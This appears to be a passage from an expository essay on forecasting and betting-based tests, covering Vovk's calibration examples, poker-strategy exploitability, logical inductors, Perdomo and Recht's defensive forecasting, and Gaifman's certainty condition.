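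In an extreme example from Vovk and colleagues, Skeptic stakes a fixed share of the capital on rain every day, whatever the forecast, to check that the forecasts are not too low on average. Forecaster can defend against this by saying every day that rain is certain. Each ticket then costs 1 and pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, so Skeptic never gains anything, even though the forecasts are useless. If Skeptic also checks that the forecasts are not too high, Forecaster can still pass by saying only 0 or 1. Better tests rule these forecasts out, but Vovk and colleagues describe even full calibration as far from sufficient for good forecasting.

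Poker programs also contain estimates that can be right or wrong, and a program with accurate estimates can still be exploitable. Brown and Sandholm's small abstraction, for example, gave an accurate estimate of what optimal play would achieve but produced a much more exploitable strategy.

Logical inductors are the best evidence that resisting bettors can lead to true beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow, including calibration and coherence in the limit. Another is that the reasoner trusts its future beliefs. If a logical inductor could reliably foresee that certain prices would rise, a trader could buy now and sell later, so the prices have to rise now.

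This is possible because proofs settle the bets, and as bets on a pattern are settled, the market's prices come to reflect that pattern before the later proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

A logical inductor's accuracy depends at least as much on the range of bettors it faces as on its bets being settled. A weather forecaster's bets are settled every day, yet an ignorant forecaster can still pass many tests. If wet and dry days alternate, someone who forecasts a 0.5 chance of rain is safe only until a bettor notices the pattern. A logical inductor faces every bettor who can find a pattern in polynomial time, so it has to learn all such patterns. The objection that unexploitable forecasts can be uninformative is therefore strongest when the class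 of bettors is narrow, just as a poker program's good result against one weak attacker is little evidence that it is hard to exploit.

Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasts can also be informative about cases that have not yet occurred, if the data are independent samples from one unchanging source. The user runs the method through n examples, keeps the forecasting rule from every step, and picks one of these rules at random for a new case. Under squared error, its expected loss exceeds that of the best of N experts by at most ln(N)/n, which is about 0.0007 for 1,000 experts and 10,000 examples. Unlike the worst-case guarantee, this one requires an assumption about the world, and it still limits the expected loss only relative to the experts.

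Even a logical inductor never approaches certainty about some truths. Suppose a program never halts, but the axioms are too weak to prove it. However long the market observes the program running, each further step is consistent with the claim that it never halts. But because no proof ever settles the bet, the inductor's price for "this program never halts" always stays below some fixed level less than 1. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner should approach certainty in such cases. As Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.
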